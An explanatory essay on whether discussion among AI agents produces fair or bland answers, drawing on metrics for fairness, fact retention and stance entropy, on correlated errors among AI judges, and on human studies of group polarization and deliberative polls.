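# Does deliberation among AI agents produce fair answers or bland ones?

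## What do fairness and blandness mean here, and how can they be measured?

AI deliberation is a group of techniques in which an AI system reaches its answer through discussion instead of in a single reply. These systems run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions in prose. An agent is one running copy of a model in the discussion. Designers can give each agent a persona, a description of a person or viewpoint to adopt, so that a single model plays a nurse, a landlord and a pensioner in the same conversation. Developers already use groups of agents to review code and screen job applicants, and researchers have proposed them for questions of public policy, where people disagree about values as well as facts. Supporters hope the discussion will weigh every perspective, while critics suspect that little of any perspective is left by the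 end.

An invented case shows the difference. A town is considering a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work or wealth. Each adult would get $600 a month, and the town would pay for this by raising local income tax and ending a $900 monthly disability supplement. Six agents, each playing a resident, discuss the plan. A warehouse worker with irregular shifts, a mother at home with small children and a student support it. A shop owner and a man near retirement object to the tax. A wheelchair user who receives the supplement would lose $300 a month and opposes the plan unless the supplement stays.

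A fair answer might read: "The group split three to three. Supporters want an income that does not depend on finding steady work. Two opponents reject the tax rise. The third would be $300 a month worse off and would change sides if the supplement stayed, but the group did not settle who should pay for that." A bland one might read: "Basic income offers real opportunities and also raises challenges. Any scheme should be financially sustainable and protect the vulnerable." All six could sign the bland answer, but a councillor reading it would not learn that the plan leaves a disabled resident $300 a month worse off.

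### Agents among themselves, and AI between people

In the town's case, every participant is a program. An AI mediator instead reads the opinions of a group of people and drafts statements meant to win their common support. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process of this kind with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The participants wrote and rated responses, a language model distilled the most widely shared ones into statements, and the participants voted on those statements. At least 84% of the participants on every side supported each final statement.

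People bring their own disagreements and can vote a draft down, whereas agents have only the disagreements that their instructions and training supply. When agents approve a text, no affected person has approved it. Some systems fall between these two cases. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), an AI mediator drafts a "bridging statement" for agents representing real lawmakers, and the agents reply with what it should keep, add or correct. Each agent's position comes from the lawmaker's recorded vote, so the agents cannot persuade one another to change positions, but the statement can still become vague.

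### Three senses of fairness

Researchers who study groups of AI agents define fairness in different ways. Yang-Smith, de Souza Santos and Abdellatif (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering*, reviewed 18 studies and found that in half of them, fairness meant less bias against social groups, most often by gender or race. In others, it meant principles of governance such as transparency, or the way agents share influence and responsibility. Governance principles apply mainly to the organisation that runs a system. Three senses are more useful for judging a discussion and its answer: equal influence in the process, representation of each view in the result, and absence of bias against a group in the outcome.

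Equal influence means that each participant has the same chance to shape the result. The wheelchair user's agent lacks it if the others never respond to what it wrote. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) defines this idea mathematically, under the name of equal voice, for a group that repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which benefits each member differently. The paper proves that equal voice is incompatible with fairness defined by outcomes, such as making the members' gains as equal as possible, so somebody has to choose which kind of fairness comes first. For example, if five residents gain from a plan and one loses, the plan passes when each has one vote, and protecting the loser means overriding the vote.

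Representation concerns the answer itself, and it can also be defined in more than one way. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish covering the views that people hold from matching how many people hold them. Their example is a proposal to expand car-free streets, on which 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change. An answer covers the views if it sets out all three, while a system matches the shares if, over many runs, its responses express the three views 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

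A model can match a population's overall opinion while misrepresenting every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% favour an option and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still gets the overall figure of 50% right.

Coverage is harder to score, since someone must decide what counts as covering a view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes OP-Bench, a 60-question test in which a judge model predicts, from 1 to 5, how well an answer would represent each of many real users. The test averages those scores within clusters of like-minded users, so that the result reflects distinct viewpoints and not only individuals. The researchers then changed the judge's instructions from assessing whether a single user would feel represented to assessing whether the answer included that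 user's perspective among others. The second standard is easier to meet, because a long list of opinions can include a view in a form that its holders would barely recognise.

Researchers test for bias in outcomes by changing a person's group, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the result changes. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 200 pairs of a job description and a résumé, made 40 versions of each pair that differed in the applicant's apparent gender and ethnicity, and compared the scores that a panel of agents gave them. Any systematic gap in scores between versions is bias. A panel could pass this test while ignoring one of its members, or fail it even though its members had equal influence, if they all shared the same prejudice.

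### Agreement and blandness

Blandness is the loss of specific facts, conditions and disagreements from an answer, which leaves general statements that few would dispute. It describes an answer's content, whereas agreement describes who says yes and who says no, so either can occur without the other. If all six agents settled on paying the $600, keeping the supplement and raising the tax further to cover both, they would be unanimous and quite specific. They could also stay split three to three while their answers lost detail, until one half spoke only of dignity and the other only of responsibility.

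Something similar happened in a discussion reproduced in *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The agents argued about a woman who had decided to stop reminding her boyfriend to renew his passport before a holiday they had both paid for. One agent began with specific details: the couple had been together for over a year, the passport had expired in May 2018, and she had raised the matter several times. Two rounds later, the agent still tended to side against her, but it no longer mentioned the date, and most of its paragraph was about boundaries, caretaker roles and the balance of support and accountability. By the end, it had also changed sides.

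Wan and colleagues measure such losses by breaking the background to a question into short, checkable facts. They mark the ones that could change a reader's judgement, divide them among the agents, and after each round have another model list the facts in each agent's text. The score is the number of facts in both the starting and later sets, divided by the number in either. The agent in the passport case started with six facts. After the second round its text contained three, two of its own and one from the other agents, which gives 2/7, or 0.29.

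The new fact lowered that score. An agent that kept all six of its facts and learned six more would get only 0.5, so a low score for one agent can result from learning as well as forgetting. The group version avoids this problem because it compares everything the agents knew at the start with everything that any of them still mentions.

Counting facts does not measure whether an answer takes a definite position. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, measure this with a specificity scale for policy statements. A statement gets 0 if it has no clear stance, 1 if it gives a general direction, 2 if it sets one definite parameter, and 3 if it sets several parameters that depend on one another. The bland answer about basic income would get 0. "Pay every adult $600 a month" would get 2, and a version that also specified the supplement and the tax would get 3.

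Ravi and colleagues asked 44 students to draft policies that would win as much predicted support as possible from 90 people whom an AI system had interviewed. Some students could hear the interviewees' reasons. Others saw only the support figures, and one of these described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". The students without access to reasons wrote poorer statements, scoring 0.35 against 0.46 on an index from 0 to 1, but predicted support did not reflect this difference, as both groups reached roughly 70–75%. The difference came mainly from how often statements acknowledged opposing views, and the two groups scored almost the same on specificity. The sample is small, and the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Konya and colleagues worry that their own method, which ranks statements by agreement, may favour bland or abstract ones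 because people agree with them more easily.

### Measuring how a group's views move

Political scientists had to separate several effects of discussion long before AI agents existed, and much of their evidence comes from deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefings, have them talk in small moderated groups, and then survey them again. The participants do not have to reach a joint decision.

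In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues define three ways a group's views can shift, and find little of each in 21 such polls. They place each person's view on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. The group's mean is m₁ before the discussion and m₂ after it. The standard deviation, which measures how far views typically lie from the mean, is s₁ before and s₂ after.

- Homogenization is the fall in spread: H = s₁ − s₂.
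- Polarization is movement of the mean towards the extreme that was nearer at the start: P = (m₂ − m₁) × S, where S is +1 if the group began above 0.5 and −1 if it began below.
- Domination is movement of the mean towards the starting mean of the advantaged members: D = (m₂ − m₁) × R, where R is +1 if the advantaged members' starting mean lay above the group's and −1 if it lay below.

A negative result means that the group's views spread out, became more moderate, or moved away from those of the advantaged. Luskin and colleagues count men, the better educated and the better off as advantaged.

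Five people might hold views at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.283. If discussion brings all five to 0.6, H is 0.283 and P is zero, so the group has homogenized without polarizing. If all five end at 0.8, H is still 0.283 but P is +0.2, so the group has both homogenized and polarized. A group can also polarize without homogenizing. If three people at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 move to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, their views become more extreme on average but stay as far apart as before.

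A statement can therefore be both extreme and bland. A group that converges on 0.8 may publish something like "the town should boldly embrace basic income", which strongly favors one side but gives no detail.

Domination (D) depends on where the richer members started. If the two richest of the five began at 0.8 and 1.0, their mean was 0.9, and a move by everyone to 0.8 gives D = +0.2. If they had begun at 0.2 and 0.4, the same move would give −0.2. D doesn't show why the group moved, so it is the same whether the richer members talked over the rest or had the better argument. AI agents have no income or schooling, so anyone who applies the measure to them must first decide what counts as an advantage, such as speaking first or running on a stronger model.

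Ganesh and colleagues use measures similar to the first two for AI agents. They call a fall in variance (the square of the standard deviation) "conformity", and they use "homogenization" for a broader pattern that also includes polarization and a gradual slowing of change in the group's mean. They too observe that agents can converge without becoming more extreme, or become more extreme without converging. However, they define polarization as any movement of the mean closer to either end of the scale. A group that goes from 0.55 to 0.1 has polarized by their definition, but its P is −0.45 because it moved away from the side it started on. The formula of Luskin and colleagues is therefore better for testing whether discussion strengthens a group's existing leaning.

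Many experiments with AI agents record only a yes or a no. For such answers, Wan and colleagues use stance entropy, which measures how evenly a group is divided. The formula is E = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of agents who hold a given position and the sum covers all positions. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. Six agents split 3–3 have an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two positions. A 5–1 split gives 0.65 bits, and a 6–0 split gives zero.

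Entropy falls by only 0.08, to 0.92, when one agent switches sides in a 3–3 split, but by 0.65 when the last dissenter gives in. Entropy is therefore very sensitive to the loss of a lone objector, which is useful here, but it doesn't measure which side won, how strongly anyone feels or what reasons survive. When Wan and colleagues instructed agents to be stubborn in one test, stance entropy stayed much higher than usual, but the agents lost their facts at nearly the same rate.

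### When agreement is evidence

The classic argument for treating agreement among six agents as a sign that they are right is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes between two options, one of them correct. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) explains that the original version assumes that all voters are equally competent, that each is more likely to be right than wrong, and that they vote independently. Under those conditions, larger groups are more likely to reach the correct answer. Three voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time, and eleven produce one 92% of the time.

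AI judges' errors are far from independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten AI judges pick the better of two responses and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. They calculate the equivalent number of independent judges as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation, which gives about 3.5 for the ten judges. Using models from different companies did not make the errors independent. The correlation was 0.56 for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, so the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. These three were right more than 90% of the time on that test, but their agreement added little to the evidence from one of them alone.

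Shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate than its best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that erred on a question tended to choose the same wrong option. In the model presented in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the right answer gets the most votes when errors are unrelated, because the wrong votes scatter, but correlated errors can give a wrong answer the majority.

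All of this assumes an answer key. There is none for whether a town should adopt a basic income, though there is one for parts of the question, such as what the plan would cost. The jury theorem doesn't apply to the rest, and unanimity among agents there isn't evidence that they are right. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) treats convergence in policy discussions as a failure, because it sees finding out where different perspectives lead as the only reason to hold them. That is too strong as a general rule. The shop owner might drop an objection on learning that the tax rise is half what she had feared, and nothing of value would be lost. But the paper rightly puts the burden on anyone who presents agreement as a success to show what produced it.

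Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, takes a more useful goal, "meta-consensus", from research on citizens' assemblies. In these assemblies, people chosen by lot, usually to form a cross-section of the population, learn about an issue, discuss it and make joint recommendations. Meta-consensus is a shared understanding of how the considerations in play lead to different preferences, and people can reach it while they still disagree about what to do. The six agents could vote three to three and still have it, if they all accepted that their disagreement was over the tax and the $300 a month.

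## When does discussion push people to extremes?

Discussion can make a group both more extreme and more uniform, as it did with the five imaginary people who all ended at 0.8. Psychologists have seen both effects together in real groups since the 1960s, although they at first mistook this for a preference for risk.

### From the "risky shift" to group polarization

In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, gave people a set of written dilemmas. In one, an engineer with a secure but modestly paid job could join a new company that would pay more if it survived. Participants each stated the lowest chance of success at which they would advise the engineer to move, then discussed the dilemma in a small group and agreed on a figure. The groups accepted worse odds than their members had accepted on average beforehand, even though committees had a reputation for caution. Psychologists called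 this the "risky shift".

On some dilemmas, though, such as whether a quarrelling couple should go ahead with their wedding, groups tended to become more cautious than their members had been. As researchers collected more of these "cautious shifts", they noticed that discussion moved people further in the direction they already leaned, whether towards risk or towards safety.

Discussion also pushed people to extremes on questions that didn't involve risk. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported this for political attitudes in 1969, and David Myers and George Bishop reported it for racial attitudes a year later. *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* (Sunstein, 2002) lists examples from research in more than a dozen countries. After discussion, white participants inclined to racial prejudice became less willing to blame white racism for the conditions of African Americans in cities,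 while those without that inclination became more willing.

Discussion generally moves a group's average view further in the direction it already leaned, which is a positive P in the notation of Luskin and colleagues. The name for this, "group polarization", can mislead because it refers to movement within one group, not a split into two camps. However, two groups that lean opposite ways will drift apart if each follows this pattern. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, adds that the pattern applies both to the decision a group makes together and to the opinions its members give privately afterwards. Researchers have since looked for both kinds of movement among AI agents.

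### Lopsided arguments and the group's approval

One explanation is that like-minded people hear a lopsided set of arguments. Suppose there are twelve equally good arguments about a town plan, six on each side, and four neighbours lean slightly in favour. Each knows two arguments for the plan and one against, but they don't all know the same ones. Together they know all six arguments for the plan and only two against. After they share them, each neighbour knows three times as many arguments for the plan as against it, up from twice as many.

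As far as they can tell, all four neighbours now have better grounds for supporting the plan than before. Nobody lied or bullied anyone, but the four opposing arguments that would have balanced theirs were known only to people who weren't there. The neighbours have also become more alike, since they began with different arguments for the plan and ended with the same list. Real groups can do worse, because members often hesitate to mention facts against the view the others seem to be settling on.

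The other explanation is that people can shift without hearing any new arguments, because they have an idea of where they stand compared with others and want the group to think well of them. Sunstein gives the example of someone who thinks she favours gun control more than most people do, and who joins a group that strongly favours it. If she keeps her position she now looks lukewarm, so she takes a stronger one. Members below the group's average move up towards it, while those above it have little reason to come down and may go further in the direction the group admires. As a result, the average rises and the spread of views narrows.

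These explanations are compatible, and Sunstein adds a third. People tend to hold moderate views when they are unsure, and agreement from others makes them more confident. In several experiments, people became more extreme after learning only that others shared their opinion.

Sometimes the question gives one side an advantage, whoever is in the group. David Schkade, Daniel Kahneman and Sunstein found this when they studied how juries set punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company. Jurors who argued for a higher sum had an advantage over those who argued for a lower one. In 27% of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as the highest figure any juror had chosen beforehand.

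### Ten groups in Colorado

The best-known test on political questions took place in Colorado in 2005. Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 people from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, screened them for ideology and formed ten like-minded groups. The issues were global warming, affirmative action (measures that favour disadvantaged groups in hiring and university admissions) and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants first recorded their own opinions, then discussed each issue in their groups for 15 minutes. They were told to seek consensus, and afterwards they gave their own opinions again, anonymously.

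After the liberals and conservatives talked separately for 45 minutes, the liberals' mean rose from 8.07 to 8.50 on a ten-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, and the conservatives' fell from 3.48 to 2.26. The gap between them grew by more than a third, from 4.59 points to 6.24. The conservatives moved almost three times as far, perhaps partly because the liberals started closer to the end of the scale. Groups polarized in 26 of the 30 discussions.

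The groups also became more uniform. The median standard deviation within a group fell about 40%, from 1.17 to 0.69. Each group was also moving away from the people it had not heard from, so the narrower spread alone could be mistaken for a sign that the groups were finding common ground. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), a later article on the same experiment, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie stress that the anonymous answers shifted too. The participants were therefore not just saying what the group wanted to hear.

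It is unclear how far this generalizes, because the design favored polarization. Screening removed most of the opposing arguments, no balanced briefing restored them, and the request for consensus made holding out awkward. The experiment varied none of these conditions, so it can't show how much each contributed. Deliberative polls reverse all three, and Luskin and colleagues found little polarization in them across 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. Sunstein had already attributed the lack of systematic polarization in such polls to their setting, in which participants receive materials with the competing claims on each issue.

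### Like-minded groups with rules

Deliberative polls differ from the Colorado groups in so many ways that we can't tell from comparing them which one affects the outcome. Finnish political scientists therefore kept the like-minded groups and changed the conditions of discussion. Their first experiment, held in Turku in spring 2012, was about immigration. They surveyed a random sample of adults, scored each person from 0 (most opposed) to 14 (most welcoming), left out those near the middle and invited people from both sides.

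The study had 207 participants, in 15 like-minded groups and 11 mixed groups with four people from each side. Everyone saw a slide show of basic facts and received written rules about giving reasons and respecting other opinions. The groups then met for four hours, including lunch, with a trained moderator who stepped in if someone dominated or withdrew.

Opponents of immigration who talked only to one another became more welcoming by 0.67 points, contrary to the general rule that like-minded groups become more extreme. Three weeks later, their mean had risen from 5.05 to 6.15. Opponents in mixed groups moved further on the day of the discussion, from 4.33 to 6.12. Supporters' views stayed roughly the same in mixed groups and polarized slightly in like-minded groups.

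In a control group that only filled in the surveys, opponents also softened, by 0.49 points, and supporters cooled by 0.51. Extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer the same questions twice, and the surveys may have set some people thinking. Compared with the control group, the like-minded opponents had moderated by only 0.18 points at the end of the day, and the supporters' polarization looks larger than it did at first. The most hostile opponents were also less likely to turn up. The experiment still counts against the idea that like-minded groups always polarize, but it is weaker evidence that discussion moderates them.

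Some participants also moved in the opposite direction from the average. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) compared participants who became more extreme with those who became more moderate, and found no difference in their socioeconomic, cognitive or emotional profiles. The makeup of the group seems to have mattered more. A later review, *Internal dynamics at work* (Lindell, 2023), names the scarcity of immigrants in the groups as one important reason why some participants moved in an anti-immigrant direction.

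Every group in Turku had rules and a moderator, so the researchers could not tell what effect these had. A second experiment, in November 2014, addressed this question. Participants discussed the status of Swedish, Finland's second national language, which pupils at Finnish-speaking schools have to study. *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed 187 Finnish speakers in like-minded groups, some for Swedish and some against. All received neutral information about the history, law and teaching of Swedish, then talked for two hours, face to face or by video.

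About half the participants were randomly assigned to groups with a moderator and five rules. The rules called for equal participation, reasons for opinions, respect and openness, and an effort to see the matter from other people's positions, and stated that no opinion was right or wrong. In the other groups, people talked freely, and a moderator was present but did not intervene. The table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 14, where higher numbers are more favourable to Swedish.

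| Starting view | Discussion | People | Mean before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Swedish | Rules and moderator | 46 | 4.15 | +0.32 |
| Against Swedish | Free | 42 | 4.15 | −0.25 |
| For Swedish | Rules and moderator | 52 | 10.24 | −0.03 |
| For Swedish | Free | 47 | 10.18 | +0.37 |

Free discussion made both supporters and opponents more extreme. In groups with rules and a moderator, opponents moved towards the middle and supporters stayed where they were. Counting movement towards the nearer extreme as positive, the average change was +0.31 in the free groups and −0.16 in the moderated ones. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund, 2019) draws the same conclusion from the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

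The effect is small, about half a point on a 14-point scale. Lindell and colleagues used one-sided tests with a lenient significance threshold, and they treated people who had talked together as independent of one another. They also tested the rules and the moderator together, so we can't tell which of the two caused the effect.

The free groups in Finland polarized by about 2% of the scale, while the Colorado groups moved by roughly 8%. The countries and issues differ, but the Finnish participants had all read the same neutral facts, which may have limited the shift. The free groups still polarized, which suggests that a fact sheet is not enough by itself. It can correct what people believe about school timetables without supplying the other side's arguments or changing what the group approves of.

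### When a group's norms pull towards the middle

Like-minded people can also moderate one another without rules of discussion, if they share a norm that favours moderation. For *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025) gave each of 216 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe, ten points worth €0.50 each to keep or give to a local refugee organisation. Participants first decided alone. They then chatted anonymously in groups of three for up to 15 minutes, voted on how much each member should keep, and decided alone again.

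Groups made up only of selfish members, who had kept nine points on average, voted to keep 7.2. If the general rule always held, they would have voted to keep more than nine. A plausible reason is that "let's keep it all" is hard to defend in front of others, even if they privately want the same thing, while an even split is easy to propose. Groups of generous members shifted slightly the other way, from 2.9 points to 3.4, but that change could easily be chance.

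The moderation did not last. When the selfish participants decided alone again, they kept 8.6 points, which is not significantly different from what they kept at first. Their own preferences had mostly not changed, even though their joint decision had, so a moderate group decision is poor evidence that anyone has been persuaded. The voting rule made little difference overall. Of the 37 groups that could have used the median vote, 29 voted unanimously anyway. This suggests that small groups may drift into agreement even when nobody asks them to, which matters for the Colorado result. One weakness is that the researchers moved the line between selfish and generous from five points to six after seeing the first decisions.

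### Should like-minded people talk among themselves?

Sunstein warns that when discussion pushes a group further in whatever direction it happened to lean, an effect called group polarization, there is little reason to think the discussion has improved the group's judgement. Two groups that start on opposite sides of a factual question and both become more extreme can't both be getting closer to the truth. He expects groups to polarize most when their members share a strong identity and meet regularly without hearing other views, and he sees this as a source of social fragmentation and even fanaticism.

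Some political theorists think this treats every move to an extreme as a mistake. Lindell describes their view that discussion may make a person more extreme by clarifying what she wanted all along. That is possible on a question of values such as civil unions, but it fits the Colorado results less well. People who were each working out their own position would have no obvious reason to end up so much closer to their neighbours.

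A stronger reply is that people who rarely get a hearing need separate discussion. Sunstein accepts that members of low-status groups often stay quiet in mixed company, so a society that discouraged separate discussion would lose arguments it needs. *Deliberative democracy and inequality* (Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond, 2009) argues that mixed forums favour people with more education and practice in formal argument, and that appeals to the common good often express the interests of dominant groups in general terms. It therefore proposes that disempowered people, meaning those who are harder to organize and have less influence on policy, should have time to confer among themselves within public forums.

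In the invented town, the wheelchair user could first meet other residents who receive the disability supplement. One might know what a replacement wheelchair costs, another how long an appeal takes, and a third which jobs would end the payment. The same pooling that made the four neighbours overconfident would let this minority build a case that none of them could have made alone in a room with five other people talking about tax.

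Karpowitz and colleagues support this arrangement with reservations, because a like-minded group may suppress its own doubters and people it left out may reject its conclusions. The researchers propose placing the separate discussion between two periods of contact with people and institutions outside the group, so that it is one stage in a wider debate. They tried this on the topic of a city-run broadband service, using a consensus conference, in which a panel of lay people questions experts and writes recommendations. The participants gained knowledge and trust, considered a range of views and persuaded outsiders that their conclusions deserved a hearing.

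That is one case, on a subject that few people build an identity around. The Finnish experiments offer some support, since their moderated groups mostly avoided polarization, but the members were strangers who met once, and the researchers had sorted them by opinion, not by disadvantage. A tenants' union or a disability organisation has a shared identity and meets every month, and Sunstein expects polarization to be strongest under those conditions. For groups like these, the most important part of the proposal is the contact with outsiders before and after, and none of these experiments tested it.

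## When does discussion improve people's judgements?

In a deliberative poll, organisers assign people to discussion groups at random, so participants usually meet someone who disagrees with them in the first session. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, began developing the method in the late 1980s and ran the first poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2025) counted 160 earlier projects in the same format when it reported on a poll in Pennsylvania. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the stages:

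1. A committee whose members disagree about the topic checks a briefing booklet for accuracy and balance. The booklet gives arguments for and against each proposal.
2. A random sample of the public answers a questionnaire before seeing any of this material.
3. The participants meet in small groups, usually over a long weekend. Moderators bring up the arguments on each side, keep their own views to themselves and never call for a vote.
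4. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who hold different views.
5. Everyone answers the same questionnaire again, in confidence.

Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without getting the booklet or joining the discussion, so researchers can allow for changes that would have happened anyway. Discussion seems to be necessary for opinions to change much. Fishkin and colleagues note that in polls that tested information alone, the people who received it changed their opinions little or not at all.

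### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 registered American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas at an event called America in One Room. In groups of about 13, they discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 only filled in the questionnaires.

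Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of these proposals as extremely polarized. On each, at least 15% of Democrats gave the most extreme rating at one end of the scale, at least 15% of Republicans gave the most extreme rating at the other end, and most members of each party who took a side chose the same side as their party's extreme raters.

The parties' averages moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, and the researchers count 19 of these changes as significant. The 19 include a Pacific trade agreement, where the gap did not narrow significantly but the Republicans crossed the midpoint and joined the Democrats in supporting it. The averages for four other proposals show how differently the parties could move.

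| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

On refugees, Democrats became more extreme, but the gap narrowed because Republicans moved much further in the same direction. Both parties turned against the savings bond, which most Democrats had supported. "Depolarization" here means that the parties moved closer together, not that people necessarily ended up in the middle. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party, by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans on a 0-to-100 scale.

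The control group's views hardly changed, and on 20 of the 26 proposals the parties converged significantly more among the participants than in the control group. The usual drift of extreme answers towards the middle therefore probably explains little of the narrowing, even though the researchers had picked these proposals for their wide gaps. On the 21 less polarized proposals, where there was less distance to close, the parties moved significantly closer on only five.

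A slanted booklet would be harder to detect, because the control group never saw it. But a consistent liberal tilt seems unlikely. Although views on immigration moved strongly in favour of migrants, Democrats lost enthusiasm for several of their own side's most ambitious economic proposals, partly over the cost. More than 90% of participants also strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

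### Ten months later

Most of the changes in opinion did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again in 2020 and combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but ten months later it had risen to 4.01. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79 and then fell to 4.34. After the researchers accounted for changes in the control group, the long-term effect on policy views appeared to vanish. The warmer feelings towards the other party faded similarly.

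Voting was different. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among the participants and by 4 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group, knew more about politics in general and were more confident that their opinions were worth hearing.

But the 24-point difference greatly overstates the weekend's effect. The control group was already 0.33 points more conservative before the weekend, and its share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points higher. In the researchers' model, which adjusts for such differences, opinion changes over the weekend account for about two percentage points of support for Biden, or five to six points among people near the political middle.

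Fishkin and colleagues argue that fading opinion changes don't undermine a poll meant to advise a government. They say the poll records what a cross-section of the public thinks while the arguments are fresh, and that people naturally drift back once they return to their usual news and friends. This is a fair defence of the poll as consultation, but it gives less support to the hope that a weekend of discussion will leave people with better-founded views.

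### Twenty-one polls

America in One Room could have been a lucky case. Luskin and colleagues' study of 21 polls is a broader test, covering 5,736 people in 372 small groups and 139 policy issues. The table shows the averages of their three measures, on the scale from 0 to 1, over all 2,601 group-issue pairs.

| Measure | Average | Share of combinations above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
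| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination | −0.015 to 0.008 | 44.7% to 48.5% |

These averages are tiny. In a group of twenty with a typical spread of views, homogenization would be 0.015 if one person moved from 0.2 to 0.3, another moved from 1 to 0.9 and nobody else moved. Domination is given as a range because advantage was measured by sex, education, income, or all three together. By every measure, fewer than half the groups moved towards their advantaged members' initial view.

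Participants' views moved by an average of 0.203, or about two points on a ten-point scale. Part of that is noise, because people seldom give exactly the same answer twice. Noise mostly cancels out in a sample's average, but sample averages still moved by 0.092 per issue, which is better evidence that the events changed opinion.

Luskin and colleagues infer that the participants were mostly weighing arguments. If people had mainly been seeking approval and avoiding conflict, groups should usually have become more uniform, more extreme and closer to the views of their advantaged members. Weighing arguments doesn't generally push groups in any of these directions, so each change should occur about half the time. The results fit this account, but they would also fit groups that drifted for arbitrary reasons. The three measures also can't detect a bias that affects every group alike, such as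 a misleading expert.

### Why these groups did not polarize

The like-minded groups in Colorado usually became more extreme, so something about deliberative polls must make a difference. Luskin and colleagues point to three features of their design. The organisers don't ask for a joint decision, whereas a group told to find consensus will converge just by following instructions. They also discourage votes, shows of hands and statements such as "I prefer this policy" during the discussion, which makes it harder to see a majority and join it, and encourage people to discuss what a policy would do and whether that would be good. Finally, they randomly select participants and randomly assign them to groups, which brings a wider range of arguments into each room.

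Each explanation is plausible, but the study did not vary any of these features experimentally. It therefore can't show which of them matters, or whether the balanced booklet, the moderators and the experts account for most of the effect. Luskin and colleagues suggest experiments to find out. The answer would also help people who design discussions among AI agents, since they too must choose whether to ask for a consensus or for each agent's own final view.

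Much of this evidence comes from people with an interest in the method. Fishkin, who invented it, is an author of the study of 21 polls and of both papers on America in One Room. Several of his co-authors help run such polls. They have made the data from the 21 polls and the follow-up public, so others can check the calculations.

In June 2010, a different organisation, AmericaSpeaks, ran a one-day event that allows a partial comparison. Nearly 3,000 people in 19 cities discussed how to reduce the US budget deficit. They had balanced reading material and moderators, as in a deliberative poll, but local groups had recruited them, so they were not a random sample. The organisers seated them at random, at tables of about ten. By chance some tables were more liberal than others, which let researchers measure how the people at a table affected one another's opinions.

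The researchers separated shifts in a person's general left–right outlook from shifts on a single policy, and both from random error in survey answers. People's general outlook moved towards that of their table. Liberals at liberal tables and conservatives at conservative tables showed no shift beyond this, and the researchers concluded that the groups had not followed Sunstein's pattern of polarization. They found the same in data from a 2007 event on health care in California.

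This conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because the test rules out only an extra pull on people who already lean the table's way. If everyone at a conservative table moves to the right, Luskin and colleagues' formula counts that as polarization, even if the conservatives move no further than anyone else.

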